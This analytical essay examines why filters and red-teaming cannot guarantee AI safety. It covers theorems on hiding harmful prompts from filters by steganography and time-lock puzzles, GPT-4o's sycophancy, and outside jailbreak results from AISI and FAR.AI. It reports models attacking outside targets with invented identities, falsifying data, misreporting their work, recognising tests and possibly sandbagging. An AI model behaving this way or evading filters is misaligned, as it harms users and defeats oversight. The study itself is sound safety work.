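Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that no separate filter can perfectly catch what a model lets through if it judges text by its meaning. They begin with programs, since models can write malicious code. Rice's theorem, a classic result about computation, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted, unless the rules permit every behaviour or none.

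Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the undecidability result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Spelda and Stritecky therefore overstate the point when they write that the filtering problem is "formally undecidable" and call this the ultimate obstacle. For real systems, Glukhov and colleagues offer a different theorem, which covers texts of limited length.

Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to length n, and P the subset that a filter permits. (This P has nothing to do with the probabilities above.) The theorem assumes that the model can rewrite its answer using any reversible code g that a user describes. It also assumes that if a text x is forbidden, its coded version g(x) must be forbidden too whenever the recipient can decode it. Finally, the filter has no information about which codes the recipient can reverse. Under these assumptions,

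P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

so the filter must block everything or permit everything.

Suppose the filter permits some text a and forbids some text b. There is a reversible code that turns b into a. The user might have that code and could then recover b from a, so the filter should have forbidden a too. This contradicts the supposition, so no filter can permit some texts and forbid others.

The argument is valid, but its assumptions are very generous to the attacker. Suppose a is "good morning" and b is the instructions for a bomb. To choose a code that turns those exact instructions into "good morning", the attacker must already have them, and so learns nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a general code, such as encryption, that can be chosen without knowing the answer. Encrypted text usually looks scrambled, and a filter can block scrambled text, though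 this inconveniences users with an innocent reason for it. Glukhov and colleagues reply that forbidden text can be recoded to pass whatever check the filter applies.

They describe another problem that affects every kind of filter. A user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful, even though each decision to permit an answer may be reasonable. The user must already know how the pieces fit together, or learn it from the model, so the danger depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the assembly.

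### Filters that run faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used tools from cryptography to prove a more precise result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. The filter has to be much faster than the model, because a company gains little from a filter that costs as much to run as the model itself. It also has to accept nearly all harmless prompts, which come from a highly varied source G.

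They show that for any such G, there exist a model M′ and a second source of prompts, G′, which make M′ produce harmful output. For every filter F that runs significantly faster than M′,

Pr[F accepts a prompt from G′] ≈ Pr[F accepts a prompt from G]

Since the filter accepts nearly all innocent prompts, it must accept nearly all the harmful ones too.

The proof relies on hiding a message in the choice of words. An innocent source picks each word partly at random. G′ replaces the random numbers behind those choices with an encrypted request that looks just as random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. M′ recovers the numbers from the words, but it must solve a time-lock puzzle before it can decrypt the request. Anyone can set such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a fixed, long time, which is available to the model but not to the filter.

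This argument needs time-lock puzzles to exist, which nobody has proved. The version that Ball and colleagues use asks for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to square r again and again, t times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the last. The hardness assumption is that no other shortcut exists.

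Ball and colleagues also prove theorems for cases where the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, even a filter with far more time than the model cannot recognise the harmful prompts, provided that one-way functions (calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse) exist. Hiding a single request with a shared key does not require that assumption. If the attacker has only the model's public key, the proof requires secure public-key encryption.

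Ball and colleagues also consider filters on the model's answers. They prove that for every model there is a similar model, and a definition of harm, for which no efficient filter can tell the similar model's harmful answers from the original model's answers. But they construct that definition of harm specifically for the proof, and they note that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise.

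The central theorem proves that such a model can exist, but not that any company has built one. M′ searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle and follows any instructions it decrypts. Ball and colleagues concede that this is contrived, but point out that security flaws that once looked contrived have later caused real losses. In 2016, attackers used one to steal over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The comparison is fair as a warning, but it doesn't show how likely an ordinary chatbot is to behave like M′.

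They conclude that no filter can guarantee safety without access to the model's internals. Dijkstra made a similar point about his multiplier. Anthropic's newer classifiers already have some of this access.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known hardness assumption, which raises the question of whether the theorem of Ball and colleagues still stands. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula with n variables can be true. According to the hypothesis, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the new algorithm's running time as 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), multiplied by a polynomial.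 That grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed c above zero.

Ball and colleagues did not assume the hypothesis, so its refutation could matter only if the new algorithm gave a faster way to solve their puzzle. One could try writing the search for the two secret primes as a 3-SAT formula. But known factoring methods already ran in subexponential time, much faster than the new algorithm's bound.

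The algorithm has no practical effect in any case. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, too many for any computer to store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the standard practical method for such problems.

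Other discoveries could do more damage to the proof. A large quantum computer would break the squaring puzzle, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, though they cite newer lattice-based puzzles that may survive. A practical algorithm showing that P equals NP, which is still an open question, would undermine nearly all of the cryptography involved. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, and argues that AI has a real chance of showing that every relevant algorithm is breakable. If public-key encryption proved breakable, the theorem that relies on it would lose its support. Filters would still be unreliable, because the other arguments against them don't depend on cryptography.

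### What the theorems leave open

A weakness can exist and still be very hard to find. To construct their prompts, Wolf and colleagues need text from the model's ill-behaved component, which an outsider who can only chat with the model doesn't have. Their stand-in worked on an open model with 13 billion parameters, but that is little evidence of how hard the same attack would be on a large commercial model behind several classifiers. In the construction of Ball and colleagues, the harmful prompts look exactly like innocent ones. People who didn't know how M′ worked could send it prompts for years without coming across a harmful one, whether they worked for the company or were hoping for a bounty. If real models were like M′, weaknesses would remain, as the pledge says, but its expectation that outsiders will report them would be wrong.

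The theorems also don't show how severe a weakness would be. The proof by Wolf and colleagues applies equally to rudeness and to help with weapons. The ill-behaved component is part of the model, so a prompt that brings it out cannot add knowledge the model never had. Such a prompt might make a model willing to give instructions for a nerve agent without making it able to give correct ones.

The theorems about filters concern decisions on single prompts or answers. A company can also look at what an account does over several weeks, so it may still detect an attacker who disguises one message perfectly. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers have long used access controls and monitoring against threats they can't eliminate.

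A developer with a narrow aim may therefore do well enough. Suppose a company wants to stop its model from explaining how to make a few known chemical weapons. Specialists can describe what a dangerous answer would contain, and a filter can block anything close to it, including some legitimate chemistry. An attacker might still get through, but would have to find a way to disguise the answer that the model can apply accurately and the filter doesn't block. Spelda and Stritecky believe that gaps in a model's training are unavoidable, but they cite evidence that classifiers on prompts and answers make jailbreaking harder. Anthropic accepts that perfect resistance is probably impossible and still invests in such classifiers.

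This argument is weaker for harms without clear boundaries. Nobody can list in advance every way a chatbot might manipulate a lonely user, and a filter that blocked everything close to emotional conversation would block much of what people use chatbots for.

### Where a complete check is possible

Dijkstra's remark has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testers can prove a function correct by trying every input, if the number of inputs is finite. The number must also be small, as the multiplier shows. A bank could similarly limit an AI system to choosing among 200 prewritten replies. Staff could read all 200 and be certain that none contained instructions for a weapon, although the system might still pick the wrong reply for a customer in trouble. Glukhov and colleagues discuss restricting a model to approved texts, and accept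 that this makes the model much less useful.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a precise specification, so it can cover far more cases than anyone could test. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved properties of small neural networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stayed below a set limit when another aircraft was distant and much slower.

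Each of those networks had 300 units that could be on or off, which allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far more than the routes through Symons and Horner's 1,000-line program. The researchers used the kind of reasoning from structure that Dijkstra wanted, rather than trying the combinations one by one. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, so algebra can rule out huge groups of patterns together.

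The method is hard to extend to large language models, which have billions of parameters. Symons and Horner argue that no general method can completely verify software that has to do arithmetic. But they also credit formal methods with impressive practical results, and say that probably no working specialist was aiming for complete generality. Their result doesn't rule out a proof about one particular model, which is what a developer needs.

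The specification may be a bigger obstacle than the size. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification is difficult to justify because the specifications of real programs are complicated and the programs keep changing. This objection is partly weaker now because AI systems can find and formalise difficult proofs, and could redo a proof each time a developer retrained a model. But they would still need to be told exactly what to prove. A limit on a collision warning can be written in one line of mathematics, but nobody has written a formula that separates a chemistry lesson from help with a weapon.

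## Why internal tests miss weaknesses that could have been found

Internal tests miss some weaknesses that are common and easy to trigger. The developer could have found them with methods it already had but failed to for practical reasons, the simplest being lack of time.

### Short testing windows

Teams with a fixed launch date tend to skip the retests at the end of a red-team exercise. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new procedure for testing for catastrophic risks. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that testers compressed the evaluations into one week to meet the leadership's launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

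OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of the testing team admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough for the tests. The team had rehearsed beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with executives that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This answers part of the criticism, because testers could reject the new version without cancelling the launch, but it didn't protect against problems that they didn't have time to find.

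OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing, according to a timeline in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, states that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. Apollo could run large numbers of tests and read the model's written reasoning on only two of those days. There was other testing too, but Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time.

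### Testers who share the designers' assumptions

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. The offline tests, which staff run on prepared sets of prompts before release, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users liked it.

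By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's tests missed this behaviour because one of the checks relied on the same assumption as the training. The update had introduced a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings as a measure in its A/B tests. If users like flattery, flattering answers will score well in both training and testing. Rarity doesn't explain the miss, because a behaviour that a company notices within two days is common, and a few hundred suitable prompts would probably have exposed it.

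The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's written principles for model behavior well. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, yet the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI companies have narrowed a practice originally meant to challenge assumptions. Their example is Israeli military intelligence, which, after failing to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War, set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. Some testers at OpenAI did voice doubts, but the company had no formal rule for stopping a launch over concerns they couldn't quantify.

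### Harms that nobody put on the list

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but sycophancy usually affects users who have done nothing malicious. After the episode, the company added a sycophancy test.

New tests often follow an incident. In 2026, earlier OpenAI models misbehaved severely while working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, in an incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that places a honeypot, a tempting target outside the assigned task, beside some of the hardest of these problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI had picked extreme cases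 and removed the usual safeguards, so this is not a rate for normal use. But at that rate, five independent runs have a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one attack, so the test needed very few runs once somebody had thought of it.

GPT-6 Astra never attacked the honeypot. The UK AI Security Institute wrote a different test, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing identities to win the trust of a project's developers. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to two in 500. Astra's perfect score on a test modelled on the last incident therefore gave little information about how it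 would behave in a fairly similar situation.

### Missing languages and specialist knowledge

A tester can't write a convincing request in a language they don't speak, or judge the reply. Majumdar and colleagues cite research that most testing processes cover only English, and that most employees who red-team have limited knowledge of linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. By contrast, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context" at the time of the sycophantic update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

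*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in labelling models' answers by hand. Someone with programming experience could judge whether malicious code would work, but might be unable to check a historical claim about an unfamiliar country and might accept a fabrication as plausible.

### How scoring hides failures

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator, often a program, counts as successful. Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators from published research on the same 1,040 answers. Two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, had given these answers to AdvBench requests under an attack that adds a machine-generated string to each request. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. The table gives the results for four of the evaluators.

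| Evaluator | Successes missed, out of 48 | Extra answers counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

In a search for weaknesses, misses are more serious than false alarms, because a person can discard a false alarm but will never look at an answer that the evaluator has passed. Many of the misses come from differences in what evaluators count as harm. OpenAI Moderation, a service that flags harmful text, has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for misinformation. It also flagged refusals just because they mentioned bombs.

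The measured success rate also depends on the threshold for counting an answer as harmful. When another model rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6 per cent. Counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3 per cent. Two evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, while the hand labels showed little difference between the two models.

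One person made the hand labels, so "missed" means only that the evaluator's label differed from that person's. The models are also small and old, and companies may score their own tests more carefully. But researchers often use inherited standards. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition.

### Testing the model without the product

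Developers often test a model without the software that surrounds it in the product. OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers that protect the public version. This makes the tests stricter in one way, because attackers face fewer barriers. But it can't reveal failures that arise only when the model and the surrounding software interact. For example, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

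AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, add more such combinations. During internal testing, OpenAI noticed agents in Codex, its coding tool, communicating with other agents working for the same user. The company acknowledges that no measurement in its Astra report captures this behaviour. The software around a model can also change its score a great deal. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks in 18.8 per cent of cases. The rate was 8.0 per cent with the instructions that users get by default, which tell the model when to ask permission.

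A test can also be set up incorrectly. The next section describes a configuration fault that affected a test of GPT-5.5. A similar problem led OpenAI to correct Astra's health scores 19 days after release.

### Changes made after the test

Companies keep changing their products after testing them. On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to its safety report to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Tests of a model that handles one request at a time do not show how it will behave as an agent that runs all day.

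Changes that look good separately can also cause problems together. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and typically tested many minor adjustments separately before combining them. Each change in the April 2025 update had looked beneficial, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

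### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave differently in real use. Apollo searched GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning for signs that the model recognised a test, and found them in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6 per cent. These rates cover only what a model writes down, so they could be too low.

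One of Apollo's most encouraging results is therefore harder to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may be more honest, better at recognising tests, or both. OpenAI tried to separate these explanations in a simulation built from its employees' real coding tasks. Astra received about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, even after OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. In that setting, at least, openly stated suspicion of being tested does not explain the improvement.

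Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra attacked targets outside the simulation it was being tested in, and the UK AI Security Institute could not tell whether it did so partly because it had recognised the simulation. That explanation would be more reassuring if models could reliably tell simulations from real systems, but in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

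A model could also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

### What a late finding costs the developer

A team that finds a serious flaw a week before launch delays its employer's product. This can distort a decision even if nobody hides anything. When the evidence is mixed, as it was with the sycophantic update, a company with a product ready to ship has a reason to trust encouraging numbers over a few testers' unease.

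William Saunders, an engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team there, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both were criticising a former employer, and OpenAI disputes that it cut corners. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer in 2024 that even when companies claim comprehensive red-teaming, the public doesn't know the results or what the testers were looking for.

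Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that keeps its standards while others drop theirs risks losing customers to less careful competitors. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision had drawn criticism.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

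Companies sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure to release it. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 28 September 2026), Zeff reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said internal tests had shown that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at asking the user's permission before going ahead. It sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

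The same day, OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day.

OpenAI had already slowed down that year. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. In early August, after internal evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. It slowed the model's development and expanded its testing, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Anthropic, its main rival, did not follow. Axios'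 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI accepted a delay despite strong commercial reasons not to.

These decisions refute the view that internal testing is only for show, but they are weaker evidence that it finds everything important. OpenAI already had tests for deception and for exceeding a task's limits, and had published results from both earlier in September. After the sycophancy episode, it had also promised to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch, having previously used such tests mainly to track progress. So in 2026 the company caught a problem it was already testing for, partly because of what it had missed in 2025. The problem was also easier to notice because the new model did worse than the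 old one. That comparison would not have revealed a weakness that both models shared.

### Which causes more time and money would cure

With more time and money, developers could extend short testing windows, test the complete product, and repeat the tests after each significant change. OpenAI, for example, could give Apollo three weeks instead of three days. Better scoring is fairly cheap, since a developer could run several evaluators and have people read the answers on which they disagree. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the eight evaluators disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 answers, and those 112 contained 39 of the 48 successful attacks.

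A company can fill gaps in language and expertise by hiring different testers, if it knows which ones it lacks. A larger budget helps less with shared assumptions and harms that nobody listed, because the same team may just spend another month writing more tests of the kind it already has. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes let volunteers among its users try a model before launch, which brings in people who don't think like its designers.

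Money doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. Hired outsiders are less exposed to it than employees, but the developer still decides how long they can test. People with no obligation to the company have no reason to protect its launch date.

A model's ability to recognise tests doesn't fit neatly into either group. Developers can pay for more realistic tests, such as OpenAI's simulation of real coding work, but outside testers face the same difficulty as employees, since even after release a model may recognise a bounty hunter's prompts as a test. An ordinary user, by contrast, may come across a failure without testing the model.

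## What outside testers found in models already tested

In 2025 and 2026, several outside groups attacked models that developers had already red-teamed. Many of the results made public come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that works with most of the leading companies. Its red team poses as an attacker and looks mainly for universal jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), universal jailbreaks matter most in hacking because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new jailbreak for each one would make the work slow and expensive.

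The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, testers could reliably get forbidden information that was roughly as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI measures how strong safeguards are by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the red team's work, Davies (2025) called this a "pretty rough metric" and gave most of the times below.

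| What AISI compared | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, other harms against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first row is AISI's main evidence that safeguards are improving. An attack that was already public worked on the older model, while the tester had to develop a new attack for the newer one, which took about forty times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. But the times may understate the improvement, because Davies reported that the red team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders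 made progress.

The third row matters more for judging a developer's claims. A company that published only the five-hour figure would be telling the truth but would give customers a very misleading idea of the model as a whole. Davies attributed the gap to companies' investment in protecting against a narrow set of requests. Protection can be patchy even within one category, and the UK AI Security Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

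More capable models don't automatically resist attacks better. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance in a public attack contest, and found that the scores accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Most of the variation seems to come from how much effort companies put into their defences, so there is little reason to expect greater capability alone to solve the problem in the next generation of models.

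Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about fifteen times as easy to break as closed ones. Users can remove a downloaded model's refusal training and switch off the classifiers around it, and the developer can't repair copies people already have. A bounty report on such a model could therefore help only with later versions.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including when the model acted as an agent over many steps. The attack took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version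 OpenAI gave it had a configuration fault.

OpenAI tested the safeguards of its next model, GPT-5.6, more intensively than those of any earlier release. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. In OpenAI's tests, an attacker using the best jailbreak from this search could at first complete 10 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

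With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the same jailbreak, compared with 83.6 per cent without the jailbreak. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability, and the safeguards alone kept the success rate at zero. But that result covers only one attack, and doesn't show how well the safeguards would block an attack that the search had missed.

Four private red-teaming firms also searched GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks from 3 June until its release on 9 July. A special interface showed them in real time how the classifiers labelled each message and how the monitoring model reasoned about it. OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything the firms found, but it doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found.

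AISI had similar access and the exact wording of the policies the safeguards enforced. It tested the system in several rounds, and OpenAI made improvements after AISI's findings. In every round up to the system card's publication, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and they appeared to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds there were or how long each one took.

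Because AISI had special access, the time it took is a poor guide to how long someone without it would need. But that access doesn't explain why OpenAI's own search missed these jailbreaks, since OpenAI had all the same information about its safeguards. The comparison is still imperfect because the system card gives no dates for AISI's rounds, and the early ones may have taken place before the automated search was complete.

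GPT-5.6 is also imperfect evidence for the pledge because, by launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. AISI's findings are therefore direct evidence that OpenAI's own testing missed serious weaknesses, but only indirect evidence that any remained in the product. The indirect evidence is still strong. AISI had just seen one round of red-teaming after another turn up similar jailbreaks, and it expected further rounds to do the same. OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and aims to make them require considerable time and effort from an attacker.

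All the jailbreaks that OpenAI attributes to AISI in this testing were for cyber misuse. OpenAI's figures suggest its defences were weaker in this area. On deliberately difficult test cases, its monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology conversations but only 80.6 per cent of those about hacking. In cybersecurity, permitted uses are also harder to separate from forbidden ones, because people who defend software have to look for many of the same flaws as people who attack it.

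### Four models under the same attacks

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, names the models it compares, which AISI rarely does. In June and July 2026, it ran the same attacks on leading models from four companies through the companies' developer APIs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

The researchers started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from published research, public code and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random by computer, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

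Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers eliminated weak attacks in stages. In each area, an attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests, and FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of them. An attack had to meet this threshold in only one area.

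| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The lower limit of $14,000 comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, which also puts the cost for Grok's weakest area, cyber, at $24. All these costs are useful for comparing models, but they apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so someone without it could not just buy a jailbreak for $58.

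More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with about 6 per cent of the random ones. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably exceed even the higher counts. Both sets of attacks mostly exposed the same weak areas in Grok and Gemini.

Automatic scoring may have made the counts too low. Timm and colleagues checked the scores against people's judgements of 600 answers. The scoring missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold. But the scoring did not check whether the harmful instructions were correct, so a universal jailbreak in this test might still give an attacker bad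 advice.

xAI had managed to close one gap since its previous model. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse of Grok 4.3, and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more.

FAR.AI believes Grok's and Google's weaknesses were avoidable, since every attack that worked belonged to a known class that other companies already defended against. The two failures are therefore limited evidence about red-teaming, because xAI and Google may not have tested or protected their models thoroughly enough. GPT-5.6 is a better case for the pledge's premise because its developer had made such a large effort, and FAR.AI found no weaknesses in it.

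### Why FAR.AI and AISI got different results

None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July succeeded, although AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's release. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, which AISI had jailbroken in six hours.

OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference, since FAR.AI tested the released products after OpenAI had responded to AISI's reports. FAR.AI also lacked AISI's inside information. It chose to write every attack in advance, leaving out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's replies. Those methods can work better against strong safeguards, but they cost too much to run across hundreds of requests. FAR.AI therefore calls its test a minimum standard, which a model can meet without being secure.

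Even among fixed attacks, the test could have missed many universal jailbreaks. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random attacks rules out only a success rate above about 0.3 per cent. In a space of 100 million combinations, that would still allow roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The true number may be zero, or it may be large enough that someone with more computing time, or better judgement about which techniques to combine, would find one.

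A model without universal jailbreaks may still have many narrow ones. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or its sister model Claude Opus 4.8. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much broader outside test of the same two models, with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. Both models resisted most attacks, but some succeeded, and a panel of three AI judges that rechecked every apparent success confirmed this. Anthropic says, however, that government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

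### GPT-6 Astra and newer models

With GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI found weaknesses that outside testers apparently did not. Four private red-teaming firms tested the model's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

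OpenAI estimates that one part of this search used 200,000 GPU hours, compared with 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The 200,000 figure leaves out other parts of the search and the computing power used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing. The two totals therefore can't be used to tell whether the company searched harder than before.

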